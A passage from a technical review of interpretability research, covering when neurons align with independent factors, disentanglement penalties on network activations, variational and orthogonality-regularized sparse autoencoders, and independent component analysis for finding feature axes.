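Whittington and colleagues prove the general result for linear neurons and independent factors that have the same variance and the same symmetric, bounded range. Among non-negative representations with a fixed total variance, each neuron in the lowest-energy ones depends on at most one factor. Several neurons may still carry the same factor, because splitting its activity between them does not increase the energy.

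In one experiment, small linear networks trained on mixtures of six independent factors separated those factors in their hidden neurons only when training combined non-negativity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. The weight penalty matters because a network could otherwise shrink its activations and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. In deep ReLU networks with nonlinear inputs, the later layers separated the factors but the early ones didn't. A penalty that encourages sparse activity did not have the same effect.

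*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for each neuron in a linear autoencoder's lowest-energy solution to carry at most one factor. The condition depends mainly on the shape of the region the data cover. It holds if every combination of the factors' extreme values occurs, even if the factors are correlated.

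If the corners are missing, mixing can use less energy. Suppose two factors take only the four pairs of values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often. The factors are uncorrelated, but the outline of these points is a square rotated 45 degrees. Neurons aligned with the factors need a shift of 1 and use 3 units of energy in total. Neurons at 45 degrees to the factors need a shift of 0.71 and use 2 units, so a network that minimizes energy would mix the factors.

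Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best representation from separated to mixed. The pattern also appeared in nonlinear networks. Removing corners damaged the alignment far more than other changes that made the factors just as dependent on each other.

### When a classifier recovers the factors behind its inputs

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) extends the argument to networks trained on labels. An unknown invertible function turns n factors z into an input, and the network turns the input into m activations h(z). A matrix U converts these into a score for each class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The true class probabilities are softmax(W\*z) for some matrix W\*. Subtracting the average row from W\* gives a matrix whose rank, n′, is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the label.

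The data could arise in two ways. In the generative process, the label comes first, as when someone thinks of a digit and then writes it. Each factor follows an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the class, so it is never negative, usually small and occasionally large. All the factors affect the label, so n′ = n. In the discriminative process, the factors come first, as when someone labels a photograph. The label depends only on a compressed measurement A\*z, so n′ can be smaller than n.

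If the layer has enough neurons, m ≥ n′, every classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss has activations

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*,

where the matrix U ignores ν(z). To reach that loss, the classifier must predict the true probabilities. The log of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is then both a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the factors. Comparing enough pairs of classes forces the part of the activations that affects the predictions to be linear in the factors. Each neuron may still mix many of them.

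When a layer has fewer than n′ neurons, the best classifier is generally nonlinear, and no linear map recovers the factors from it. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 neurons. Nonlinear encoders predicted the true probabilities better than linear encoders did when the layer had fewer than 8 neurons, and both were almost perfect with 8 or more.

#### One factor per neuron

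For the generative process, each neuron provably carries exactly one factor if the layer has as many neurons as factors (m = n = n′), the activations are non-negative, and training picks the lowest-energy solution with a fixed variance within classes. The theorem also assumes that the classes are equally common and that the factors have the same entropy in every class.

Non-negativity alone rules out rotations here, because a rotation matrix without negative entries can only reorder the axes. It still allows other mixtures, such as a pair of neurons that compute 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. If both factors are independent and exponential with mean 1, each of these neurons has variance 1 and mean 1.4, so its energy is 2.96. A neuron that encodes a single factor also has variance 1 but has mean 1, so its energy is 2, and the energy penalty therefore rules out the mixtures.

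In experiments with five factors and 100 classes, neurons were matched to factors one to one and the correlations were averaged. Every kind of network recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map. Without weight decay, which penalises large weights, only the combination of sparse, non-negative factors and a ReLU output moved towards one factor per neuron, and it did so slowly, with 3 of 10 runs reaching an average correlation of 0.90 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 runs reached that level.

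They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, keeping this weight decay. The average correlation was 0.994 when all the assumptions held. Replacing the ReLU with a linear output reduced it only to 0.968, so non-negative activations are not always necessary in practice. Flipping the sign of each factor with probability 0.1 reduced it to 0.770, and raising that probability to 0.5 reduced it to 0.049. Making the entropy vary strongly between classes reduced it to 0.662, but giving the output layer a bias for each class brought it back to 0.962.

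#### Sparse factors without aligned neurons

For the discriminative process, Zhou and Klindt prove a different kind of recovery, which allows more factors than neurons. It still requires m ≥ n′, and at most k factors can be active at once. The spark of A\*, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, must also exceed 2k (the spark condition). Different sets of factor values with at most k active factors each then give different measurements. The trained network's matrix A discards exactly the same information as A\*, so anyone who knows A can work out the factors from the activations.

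For example, the five feature directions that form a pentagon have a spark of 3, because any two of them are linearly independent but any three vectors in a plane are dependent. The guarantee therefore covers only inputs with one active feature.

The neurons may still mix many factors, and the theorem gives no method for finding A from activations alone. In a test with 16 factors and 8 neurons, a sparse solver that was given A recovered the factors almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time. Ordinary linear regression recovered only about half their variance. Sparse dictionary learning, which had to find the directions from the activations, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time and did notably worse when more were active.

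#### Vision models, language models and macaque cortex

Nobody knows the true factors behind photographs or text, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems have recovered the same factors, a unit that responds selectively in one should have a close match in the other. They gave each unit an automatic interpretability score and found its highest correlation with any unit in the other system.

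The two measures were positively related for all 12 ordered pairs of four image models. The relation was weaker among three language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. In recordings of 58 and 110 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images, the correlations were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.312). Neither is significant at the 5% level.

These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for its explanation of why neurons align. The experiment didn't test whether the systems meet the theorem's conditions, and some don't. For example, two of the image models are vision transformers, and the activations taken from them can be negative. Interpretable units could also match across models because they respond to simple properties that any image model picks up.

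### Which conditions a trained network meets

A theorem that ties features to single axes supports a claim about a network's axes only if the network meets the theorem's conditions. A transformer's residual stream meets neither of the two main conditions, because its coordinates take both signs and training doesn't give each coordinate its own adjustable noise level.

A ReLU layer trained with weight decay comes closer to meeting these conditions, because its activations are non-negative and weight decay penalizes large weights. But the exact-capacity result also requires as many neurons as factors, and nobody knows how many features a real layer represents. If the layer uses superposition, it has too few neurons. Checking Dorrell and colleagues' condition requires knowing which combinations of extreme values occur, which also requires knowing the factors.

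Researchers can test part of the energy argument without knowing the features. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* cites a study in which Bordelon and Pehlevan randomly rotated activity from mouse visual cortex and shifted it to be non-negative, to test whether the original orientation used the least energy. Researchers could run the same test on a layer's stored activations. Low energy in the original axes would fit the theory, though it wouldn't show that each neuron carries one feature. The size of each shift also depends on the most extreme input in the sample, so a few unusual inputs could change the result.

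Researchers can also impose a condition themselves by training a VAE with independent noise on a network's stored activations. Suppose the VAE's coordinates are interpretable. Multiplying all the stored activations by a random rotation Q and training again would not change the lowest possible loss or the features that achieve it, because the new encoder can first undo Q and the new decoder can reapply it at the end.

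The VAE could therefore find the same features whether they aligned with the network's neurons or lay at 45 degrees to them. Its noise explains why the features align with the VAE's coordinates. To learn whether they also align with the network's neurons, the researchers would have to check whether each VAE coordinate controls a direction in activation space that is concentrated on one neuron.

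## Applying disentanglement penalties to a network's activations

Researchers designed disentanglement penalties for the code of a VAE, which contains noise and is trained together with a decoder. A layer in an ordinary network has neither. Researchers have applied the penalties to ordinary networks in three ways, and a good score describes something different in each.

| Approach | What training changes | What a good score describes |
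|---|---|---|
| Score the stored activations as they are | Nothing | The layer's own axes, if rotated axes score worse |
| Train a variational model on the stored activations | Only the new model | The new model's coordinates |
| Add the penalty while the network trains | The network itself | The retrained network |

### Scoring stored activations

To score a layer, researchers store its activation vectors for many inputs and treat the neurons' values as a VAE's code. The KL term can't be applied directly because it requires a noise distribution for each input, and the layer produces a single vector. Treating that vector as a Gaussian with very little noise doesn't help, because the −ln det S term in the KL formula grows without limit as the noise shrinks. The covariance penalty and total correlation can still be applied, since they describe how codes are distributed over a whole dataset.

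A low penalty alone is weak evidence about the axes because white activations, for example, have a covariance penalty of zero in every rotated basis. The relevant measure is the difference between the penalty on the layer's own axes and the penalty on rotated ones, as in any rotation control.

How much alignment with the axes matters depends on what uses the activations. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) compared scores that reward alignment, such as DCI Disentanglement and the mutual information gap, with a score for whether factors occupy orthogonal directions in any basis, testing how closely each tracked the performance of simple models trained on the codes. DCI Disentanglement was more reliable on most datasets for random forests, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. The orthogonality score was better for logistic regression, which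 can use any direction. A network's next layer usually starts with a weight matrix, so it resembles logistic regression and may have no trouble using features that score badly for alignment.

### Training a variational model on stored activations

A VAE trained on the stored activation vectors has its own noise and decoder, so every disentanglement penalty can be used again. A good disentanglement score then applies to the VAE's coordinates, not to the network's neurons.

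*Neural FOXP2* (2026) looks for the parts of a language model that are specific to Hindi or Spanish. It trains a VAE-style autoencoder on each layer's residual stream and calls a few of the autoencoder's coordinates "language neurons". The name can be misleading, because these are units of the autoencoder, and the method needs a further step to map them back to units of the language model.

The new coordinates may still match the true concepts. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that independent component analysis can recover concepts from a trained, frozen encoder, up to order and scale, if the concepts are independent. It also proves that other methods can recover even dependent concepts, under suitable conditions on how each concept affects the input. A claim to have found the true concepts therefore depends on these conditions, and a low penalty doesn't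 show that they hold.

### The KL term without noise

Language models probably represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so an ordinary VAE with a small code isn't enough. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested a sparse autoencoder with a VAE's noise and KL term. The current version of their paper compares it with a Top-K sparse autoencoder. The Top-K version computes a value for each of its coordinates (latents), keeps the k largest, sets the rest to zero and reconstructs the activation vector from what remains. The variational version gives each latent a mean μ and a noise level σ, draws a random value from the distribution they define, and then keeps the k values largest in absolute value.

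The noise was intended to produce more general features. It limits each latent to about ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats, where μ is the latent's mean and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the variance of the mean is three times that of the noise, the limit is 0.69 nats, so fine distinctions between two nearly identical latents should be the first to disappear.

The experiments used GELU-1L, a small one-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The autoencoders had 2,048 latents and kept k = 256 of them. Baker and Li trained each main configuration with 13 random seeds and compared two configurations at a time by shuffling their 26 results between two groups. This test needs at least 13 seeds in each group to reach significance at five standard deviations, however large the effect.

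Public code for these models fixes σ at 1 and never draws a sample. The KL term then reduces to

½(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₂₀₄₈²),

which is half the squared length of the code, an ordinary L2 penalty. The variational model should therefore behave exactly like a Top-K autoencoder with that penalty. At first it didn't, and the two differed by 37 to 183 times the typical spread between seeds on some measures.

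Baker and Li traced all of the difference to five implementation details: phasing in the KL term, the form of the bias, the initial scale of the decoder, a projection applied to its gradients, and the distribution of its initial weights. Once these matched, the fraction of variance explained differed by only 0.0003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results varied so little between seeds that modest differences looked enormous when measured in units of that spread. Still, someone comparing the two programs as published could easily have credited the KL term with an effect that came from the initial weights or the bias.

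Rotation doesn't change the squared length of a code, so (2, 0) has the same penalty, 2, as (1.41, 1.41), which is the same code turned by 45 degrees. But if the model keeps only the largest value, it keeps all of the first code and loses half the squared length of the second. Any preference for axes in the fixed-variance model must therefore come from the selection rule and the ReLU that these models apply to each latent.

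The L2 penalty may even discourage storing each feature in one latent because, as Baker and Li note, it favours spreading a feature over several. If one latent carries a component of size c, its squared length is c². If two latents with the same decoder direction share the component equally, the total is only 2(c/2)² = c²/2.

In one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a fixed-variance variational model also scored higher than an ordinary one on one interpretability benchmark and lower on another. The ordinary model had been cut down to the same number of live latents. Both benchmarks delete latents linked to a concept and measure how selectively this removes the concept. The variational model scored 0.102 against the ordinary model's 0.020 on spurious correlation removal, and 0.106 against 0.191 on targeted probe perturbation.

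### Noise before the selection rule

Turning on the noise and letting the encoder learn its size reduced the explained variance much more. The ordinary Top-K autoencoder explained 0.900 of the variance in the activations. With sampling, this fell to 0.329 at a KL weight of only 0.0001, and to zero by a weight of 0.01. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, so sampling caused about 96% of the drop from 0.900 to 0.329.

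The problem is that the noise changes which latents the model keeps. In a trained Top-K autoencoder, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest values, where the cutoff falls, was 0.0001. The smallest standard deviation that the variational code allows is about 0.05, far larger than that gap. In one trained model, only 29% of the selected latents would have been selected without noise. Another 24% had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

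When Baker and Li ran the same token through such a model twice, the two sets of selected latents had an average overlap of 0.109, measured as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 256 latents would share about 32 out of 480, an overlap of 0.067. A researcher could hardly interpret a token's active latents when most of them change on the next pass. Reducing the noise to the minimum raised the overlap from 0.109 to 0.292 and the fraction of variance explained from 0.471 to 0.749.

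The JumpReLU selection rule keeps every latent above a learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number. Its selections were much more stable, with an overlap of about 0.71 to 0.72 when the number of active latents stayed near the target. But at the highest noise level it kept only 122 latents instead of the intended 256. Even when the number was near the target, it explained at most 0.785 of the variance, compared with 0.921 without noise, so unstable selection can't be the only problem.

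This makes it hard to carry over what worked in VAEs, where separate noise in each coordinate helped align factors with axes. Baker and Li suggest building randomness into the choice of which latents to keep, or using a prior that gives exact zeros a positive probability. They tested one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one sparsity level. Keeping 256 latents for a 512-dimensional vector isn't very sparse, and the gap at the cutoff might be larger if the model kept only 20.

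### VAEase

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, had more success by changing how the noise reaches the decoder. A VAE fills unused coordinates with standard Gaussian noise. A linear decoder can block this noise only by giving the coordinate zero weight, which turns it off for every input. A language model uses different features for different texts, so a fixed set of active coordinates suits it poorly.

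VAEase multiplies each coordinate by 1 − σ before decoding, where σ is the coordinate's noise level. The decoder receives exactly zero when σ is 1 and almost the full value when σ is close to 0. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of σ(1 − σ), which is small at both extremes, so a coordinate can be on for one input and off for another without spoiling the reconstruction. The noise level depends only on the input, so two passes over the same token scale each coordinate by the same amount, whereas in the sampled Top-K models the random draw changed the selection.

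VAEase's loss can be lower for some axes than for rotations of them. Suppose that every input lies on one of two perpendicular lines. Each input needs one active coordinate when the axes lie along those lines, but two when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. Each active coordinate adds roughly ½ ln(1/γ) nats to the KL term, where γ is the decoder's noise variance, so the rotation adds about 2.3 nats per input when γ is 0.01. If the inputs fill the plane instead, they need two active coordinates at any angle, so counting active coordinates can't identify the axes.

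The paper's main theorem has the same limitation. It assumes that the data lie on several smooth surfaces and that the code has at least as many coordinates as the sum of the surfaces' dimensions. As γ goes to zero, the best VAEase solutions reconstruct the data, and for almost every input, the number of active coordinates equals the dimension of the surface the input lies on. The theorem determines how many coordinates are active but not which directions they represent within a surface.

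In a test with three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 active coordinates, while an ordinary VAE used 13 for each. The best sparse autoencoder used 8 for each. Lu and colleagues also trained the models on about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia language model:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
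| Sparse autoencoder, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Top-K sparse autoencoder | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had both the lowest reconstruction error and the fewest active coordinates. But the models had only 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations, so the experiment doesn't show that VAEase can separate more features than the layer has dimensions, which is the usual reason for training a sparse autoencoder.

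Lu and colleagues also deliberately left open whether a person could interpret the coordinates. In their closest test, on pictures of clothing, the sets of active coordinates differed by an average of 0.68 within a class and 2.11 between classes. VAEase was trained without the class labels, so its coordinates seem to follow something in the pictures, but this result doesn't show what any one coordinate represents.

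### Penalising the network while it trains

Adding a disentanglement penalty to the network's own training changes the network being explained. This may be worthwhile if people will use the new network, but its features aren't evidence of how the original network stored its features.

The penalty also needs to favour the intended axes. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) tried to make a language model's neurons respond to fewer unrelated things. During direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it added the penalty

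‖zzᵀ − I‖²,

where zzᵀ is the features' correlation matrix and the double bars denote the sum of squared entries. Like DIP-VAE's covariance penalty with equal weights, it can reduce correlations but can't favour the neurons' axes over a rotation of them. If neurons do become more specific, the preference for their axes has to come from elsewhere, such as the activation function.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, penalised overlap between the features themselves. They began with Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and a pre-trained sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 20 could be active at once. Let D be the decoder matrix, whose columns are the feature directions. They fine-tuned the autoencoder with the loss

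relative reconstruction error + λ × (sum of squared dot products between different columns of D).

To save computation, each training step applied the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen features. The decoder was then frozen, and the autoencoder was inserted after layer 12 so that all information passed through it. With the autoencoder in place, the language model was fine-tuned on mathematical problems. *OrtSAE*, by comparison, penalises similar feature directions in a sparse autoencoder without retraining the language model.

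This penalty limits the angles between features. Rotating the residual stream and the decoder together leaves every dot product the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the stream's coordinate axes either.

#### The identifiability claim

Miller and colleagues argue that the penalty makes the features identifiable. They rely on a known theorem about a dictionary of unit-length directions. If c is the largest absolute dot product between any two directions, then a combination of at most K of them is unique when

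K < ½(1 + 1/c).

With K = 20, c must be below 1/39, or about 0.026. This is hard to achieve, because no set of 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions can have a c below about 0.020.

A small penalty doesn't establish that the dictionary meets the theorem's condition, because the penalty adds up squared dot products, while the theorem depends on the single closest pair out of more than two billion. If the directions were random, their dot products would typically be about 0.021, close to the best possible, but the closest pair's would be about 0.13, and the theorem would then cover only four active features. Miller and colleagues measured the sum over samples of 1,024 active features, so their measurement can't verify the condition for the whole dictionary.

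The theorem also assumes a fixed dictionary. It shows that the coefficients are unique for that dictionary, but another training run could still produce a different dictionary that reconstructs the activations equally well.

#### Swapping names in word problems

Nearly orthogonal features should also be easier to change one at a time. Adding α to the coefficient of feature l changes the dot product that reads feature j by α times the dot product of the two features' directions. To test this, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's names and built 3,960 examples from 30 word problems. Whenever the original name's feature would have been active, they set its coefficient to zero and set the coefficient of another name's feature to 200.

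The original name almost always disappeared, with or without the penalty. The new name appeared in 60.1% of examples without the penalty and in 70.9% with the strongest penalty in the main experiment, λ = 0.0001. Mathematical accuracy stayed about the same, so this is reasonable evidence that the penalty made the intended change more reliable. At a coefficient of 200, even a dot product of 0.1 would shift another feature's reading by 20. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses the dictionary's largest dot product to bound how far such interference can spread.

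Increasing the penalty didn't make the features measurably easier to interpret. Another language model, given a description of a feature, had to pick the matching text from five snippets. It succeeded about 40% of the time at every penalty strength, compared with 20% by chance. The descriptions became slightly less similar to one another as the penalty increased.

#### The cost to the model

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't differ significantly between penalty strengths. But the comparison model also had a sparse autoencoder in its residual stream, so the result only shows that the penalty did little further harm to accuracy. It doesn't measure what the model loses by passing all its information through 20 active features.

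A preliminary test on Wikipedia text suggests that this loss can be serious. The model fine-tuned with an autoencoder had a prediction loss comparable to that of a model fine-tuned without one, but its generated text was rarely accurate, a problem the other model didn't have. Miller and colleagues blame the fine-tuning setup rather than the penalty, and suspect that Wikipedia involves more concepts than the dictionary has features.

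A stronger penalty also left much of the dictionary unused. At λ = 0.001, the autoencoder used fewer than half as many features as without the penalty. The researchers suggest that directions with less overlap cover the space more efficiently, so fewer are needed, but they don't rule out that the optimisation failed.

### Checking a penalty on a rotated copy

Even penalties that depend on rotation can have different best axes. The previous section used data with four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with only one of two factors active at a time. Rotating these points by 45 degrees gives the corners of an upright square, (±0.71, ±0.71).

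| Penalty, averaged over the data | Original axes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared entries of C − I, where C is the covariance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Squared error after keeping only the largest value | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total correlation, in nats | 0.69 | 0 |

The top two penalties don't distinguish between the bases. The L1 penalty and the selection rule favour the original axes, where one coordinate is enough to describe each point, while total correlation favours the rotated axes, where the coordinates are independent. A researcher who reported only "a low disentanglement penalty" could therefore be describing either basis.

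A short check makes the preference visible:

1. State the full penalty, including its weights, and list any selection rule, activation function or restriction on the noise that treats coordinates separately.
2. Apply a random rotation to a copy of the vectors that the penalty scores. For a frozen layer these are the stored activations. For an autoencoder they are its codes, with the decoder adjusted to undo the rotation, because rotating the inputs and retraining wouldn't change the best possible loss.
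3. Keep the model's restrictions in place. If a VAE allows only independent noise in each coordinate, refit those noise levels after the rotation. Letting the noise covariance rotate freely would remove the very preference that Rolínek and colleagues identified.
4. Calculate the penalty for both copies, repeat with several rotations, and report the original score beside the rotated ones. If they are equal, the penalty provides no evidence for the axes. If they differ, the lower score shows which axes that penalty favours, and the claim that these are the features' axes still needs a reason to expect features to be independent, sparse or whatever else the penalty rewards.

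## Finding the rotation with independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches through the rotations for the best axes, whereas the checks so far compare given axes with rotated ones. ICA assumes that the activation vector is a linear mixture h = Ms, where M is an unknown invertible matrix and the entries of s are the strengths of independent features, called sources. It then estimates s from a sample of activation vectors alone.

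### Centring, whitening and rotating

1. **Centre.** Subtract the average activation vector, so that every coordinate has mean 0.
2. **Whiten.** Multiply by a matrix K that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. Principal component analysis gives one such K: it rotates the vectors onto the directions of greatest variance and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation.
3. **Rotate.** Search for the orthogonal matrix W that makes the coordinates of WKh as non-Gaussian as possible.

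After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found. The units of the sources are arbitrary, so we can give each source variance 1 and rescale the columns of M to compensate. The sources s and the whitened vector z = KMs are then both white, and a linear map between two white vectors must be a rotation. We can't determine which rotation from the covariance, because z stays white under every rotation.

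Counting unknowns gives the same answer. M has d² entries, and a covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. The difference, d(d − 1)/2, is the number of angles that specify a rotation in d dimensions. In a layer with 768 neurons, the covariance gives 295,296 equations for 589,824 unknowns, which leaves 294,528 degrees of freedom.

Step 3 therefore needs statistics beyond the covariance. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent variables is close to Gaussian, so mixtures tend to look more Gaussian than their sources. Independent component analysis uses this by searching for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. If entropy is the measure of Gaussianity, this search also minimises total correlation, which is the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so minimising total correlation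 means minimising the sum of the separate entropies. For a fixed variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so lowering that sum makes the coordinates less Gaussian overall.

Suppose the sources are two fair coin flips, each 1 or −1, and the layer computes h₁ = 2(s₁ − s₂) and h₂ = s₁ + s₂. These are already uncorrelated, with variances 8 and 2, so whitening only divides them by 2.83 and 1.41. The four possible points are now (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41), the corners of a square tilted 45 degrees. Principal component analysis would stop here, with each coordinate still a mixture of the two flips. Each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of −1. Rotating the axes changes this to −1.25 at 15 degrees, −1.75 at 30 degrees and −2 at 45 degrees, where it is furthest from the Gaussian value of 0. At 45 degrees the coordinates are the original coin flips, apart from their order and signs.

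Kurtosis is easy to calculate, but it averages fourth powers, so a few extreme inputs can dominate it. FastICA, the standard algorithm, usually scores each coordinate y by the average of ln cosh y, which grows only linearly when y is large. It starts from some rotation, then repeatedly updates every direction and makes the directions perpendicular again until they stop changing.

### The uniqueness theorem

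Comon proved in 1994 that when independent sources are mixed linearly and at most one of them is Gaussian, any linear map that makes the coordinates independent recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale.

The proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

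Suppose the sources (the coordinates of s) are independent, and so are the coordinates of a rotated version, y = Qs. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, any source with nonzero weight in two coordinates of y must be Gaussian, so each non-Gaussian source appears in only one. Because the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, that source's weight is 1 or −1 and no other source appears in the same coordinate. If at most one source is Gaussian, it can only appear in the one remaining coordinate, so Q is a signed permutation.

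When several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still identify the non-Gaussian ones. Rotating the Gaussian sources among themselves leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so ICA returns arbitrary axes for the subspace they span.

Nelson and colleagues point out that Comon's result guarantees that any two linear decompositions of the same data into independent parts match, but not that such a decomposition exists.

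### Why nonlinear mixing breaks it

The impossibility theorem showed that a nonlinear map can mix independent factors and leave the results independent. Nonlinear maps can also turn any two continuous measurements into independent ones, even if the originals are dependent. For example, we can replace people's foot size with its percentile, and their height with its percentile among people who have the same foot size. The two new numbers are independent because people of every foot size are spread evenly over the height percentiles for that size. Starting with height instead gives a different independent pair. The data give no reason to prefer one pair over the other, and neither pair consists of the original measurements.

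For a neural network, the condition applies to the step from features to activations. The path from the input to the layer can be nonlinear, provided the layer stores its features as a weighted sum of directions. Researchers have also proved uniqueness for some nonlinear mixtures under additional assumptions. Some proofs limit how much the mixing function can stretch distances, while others use side information and assume the sources are independent given it.

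### When two networks differ only by a linear map

If the activations of two networks differ only by an invertible linear map, they are two mixtures of the same sources, and ICA should extract the same components from both. The proof in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* shows when this holds for the last layer. It covers models that predict an answer y to an input x with the probability

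p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last layer's activation vector, g(y) is a vector for the answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token.

Suppose a second model, with functions f* and g*, gives the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of answer A by that of answer B cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

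(g(A) − g(B))·f(x) = (g\*(A) − g\*(B))·f\*(x).

With M-dimensional activations, M such pairs of answers give M equations, which we can write as Lf(x) = L\*f\*(x). If the matrices L and L\* are both invertible, then f\*(x) = (L\*)⁻¹L f(x), and the matrix (L\*)⁻¹L is the same for every input.

The proof requires the answers to vary enough that L and L\* are invertible, which takes at least M + 1 answers. GPT-2 Small has more than enough, with 50,257 tokens for 768 dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer has too few.

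The theorem describes perfectly trained models with unlimited data. The researchers tested how closely real models match it by comparing the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they looked for the linear maps that made the main directions correlate best. The last layers correlated more strongly than three earlier layers did, with an average correlation approaching 1. In small image models, the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

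#### Earlier layers

Nelson and colleagues extended the argument to layers followed by nonlinear steps. Let g now stand for everything a network does after the layer, and suppose that two networks produce the same outputs. Applying the first network's g and then the inverse of the second's turns the first network's activations into the second's. If both versions of g preserve distances, so does this combined map, and a distance-preserving map between convex regions can only be a rotation and a shift.

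Real networks do stretch distances, so the theorem allows g to stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L. It also assumes that g is smooth, that it never sends two activation vectors to the same output, and that the activations fill a convex region. After the best rotation and shift, the two layers then differ by at most

c√(2L + L²) × the diameter of the activation space,

where c depends only on the number of dimensions.

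This bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so even a 1% stretch allows an error of 2.7 times the diameter, which rules out nothing. The theorem is more useful for predicting that less stretching means a better match. Small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits followed that pattern when the researchers varied how much the decoder could stretch.

A second theorem shows that if two representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to a signed permutation with error Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ grow when some direction has very little variance, or when the best rotation scores only slightly better than its neighbours. The theorem concerns only agreement between the representations, so the sources don't have to be independent. But it assumes that ICA's best rotation is clearly better than the alternatives, which isn't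 true for Gaussian activations.

#### How much of the rotation ICA removed

To test this, the researchers took pairs of separately trained models, ran ICA on each model by itself, and matched the components by order and sign. The errors below are fractions of the diameter of the activation space. They fitted the best rotation, which also allows rescaling, to both models at once, so it indicates how well a method that uses one model at a time could do.

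| Pair of models | Reordering the neurons | ICA | Best rotation | Share of the gap ICA closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |

Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image, provide the test of the new theorem because a nonlinear decoder lies between their activations and the output. For Pythia and ResNet-18, the researchers used the last layer, which the older theorem already covers. The result for language models is therefore the weakest of the four and provides no evidence about earlier layers.

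With further assumptions, ICA should find the true factors and not just the same ones each time. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must not stretch distances much, and the model must reconstruct its data perfectly. The researchers ran ICA on the code of an ordinary autoencoder for four sets of images with known factors. ICA raised the code's average modularity, which measures how far each coordinate carries only one factor, from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. β-TCVAE did better on compactness, which measures how far each factor stays in one coordinate, scoring 0.59 against 0.40 for ICA. The researchers used the true factors to choose the settings for each method, so these are best-case scores.

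In another experiment, researchers whitened the activations of a model trained on microscope images of cells, then rotated them either with ICA or at random. They used a classifier built from decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, to detect whether a particular gene had been edited. Its AUC was 0.023 to 0.043 higher with ICA's axes for all six genes. Both versions contain the same information, so the difference comes from the axes.

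### ICA on word embeddings

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied independent component analysis to 300-dimensional word embeddings. Many of the axes had a recognisable theme, and a few of them were often enough to describe a word. "Ferrari", for example, had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

To score the axes, they took the five highest words on each one, added an unrelated word, and measured how far it stood out. A score near 1 means the added word barely stood out. ICA scored 1.57 and principal component analysis 1.13. Varimax, an older method that also searches for a good rotation, scored 1.26. All three sets of axes came from the same whitened embeddings, so only the rotation differed.

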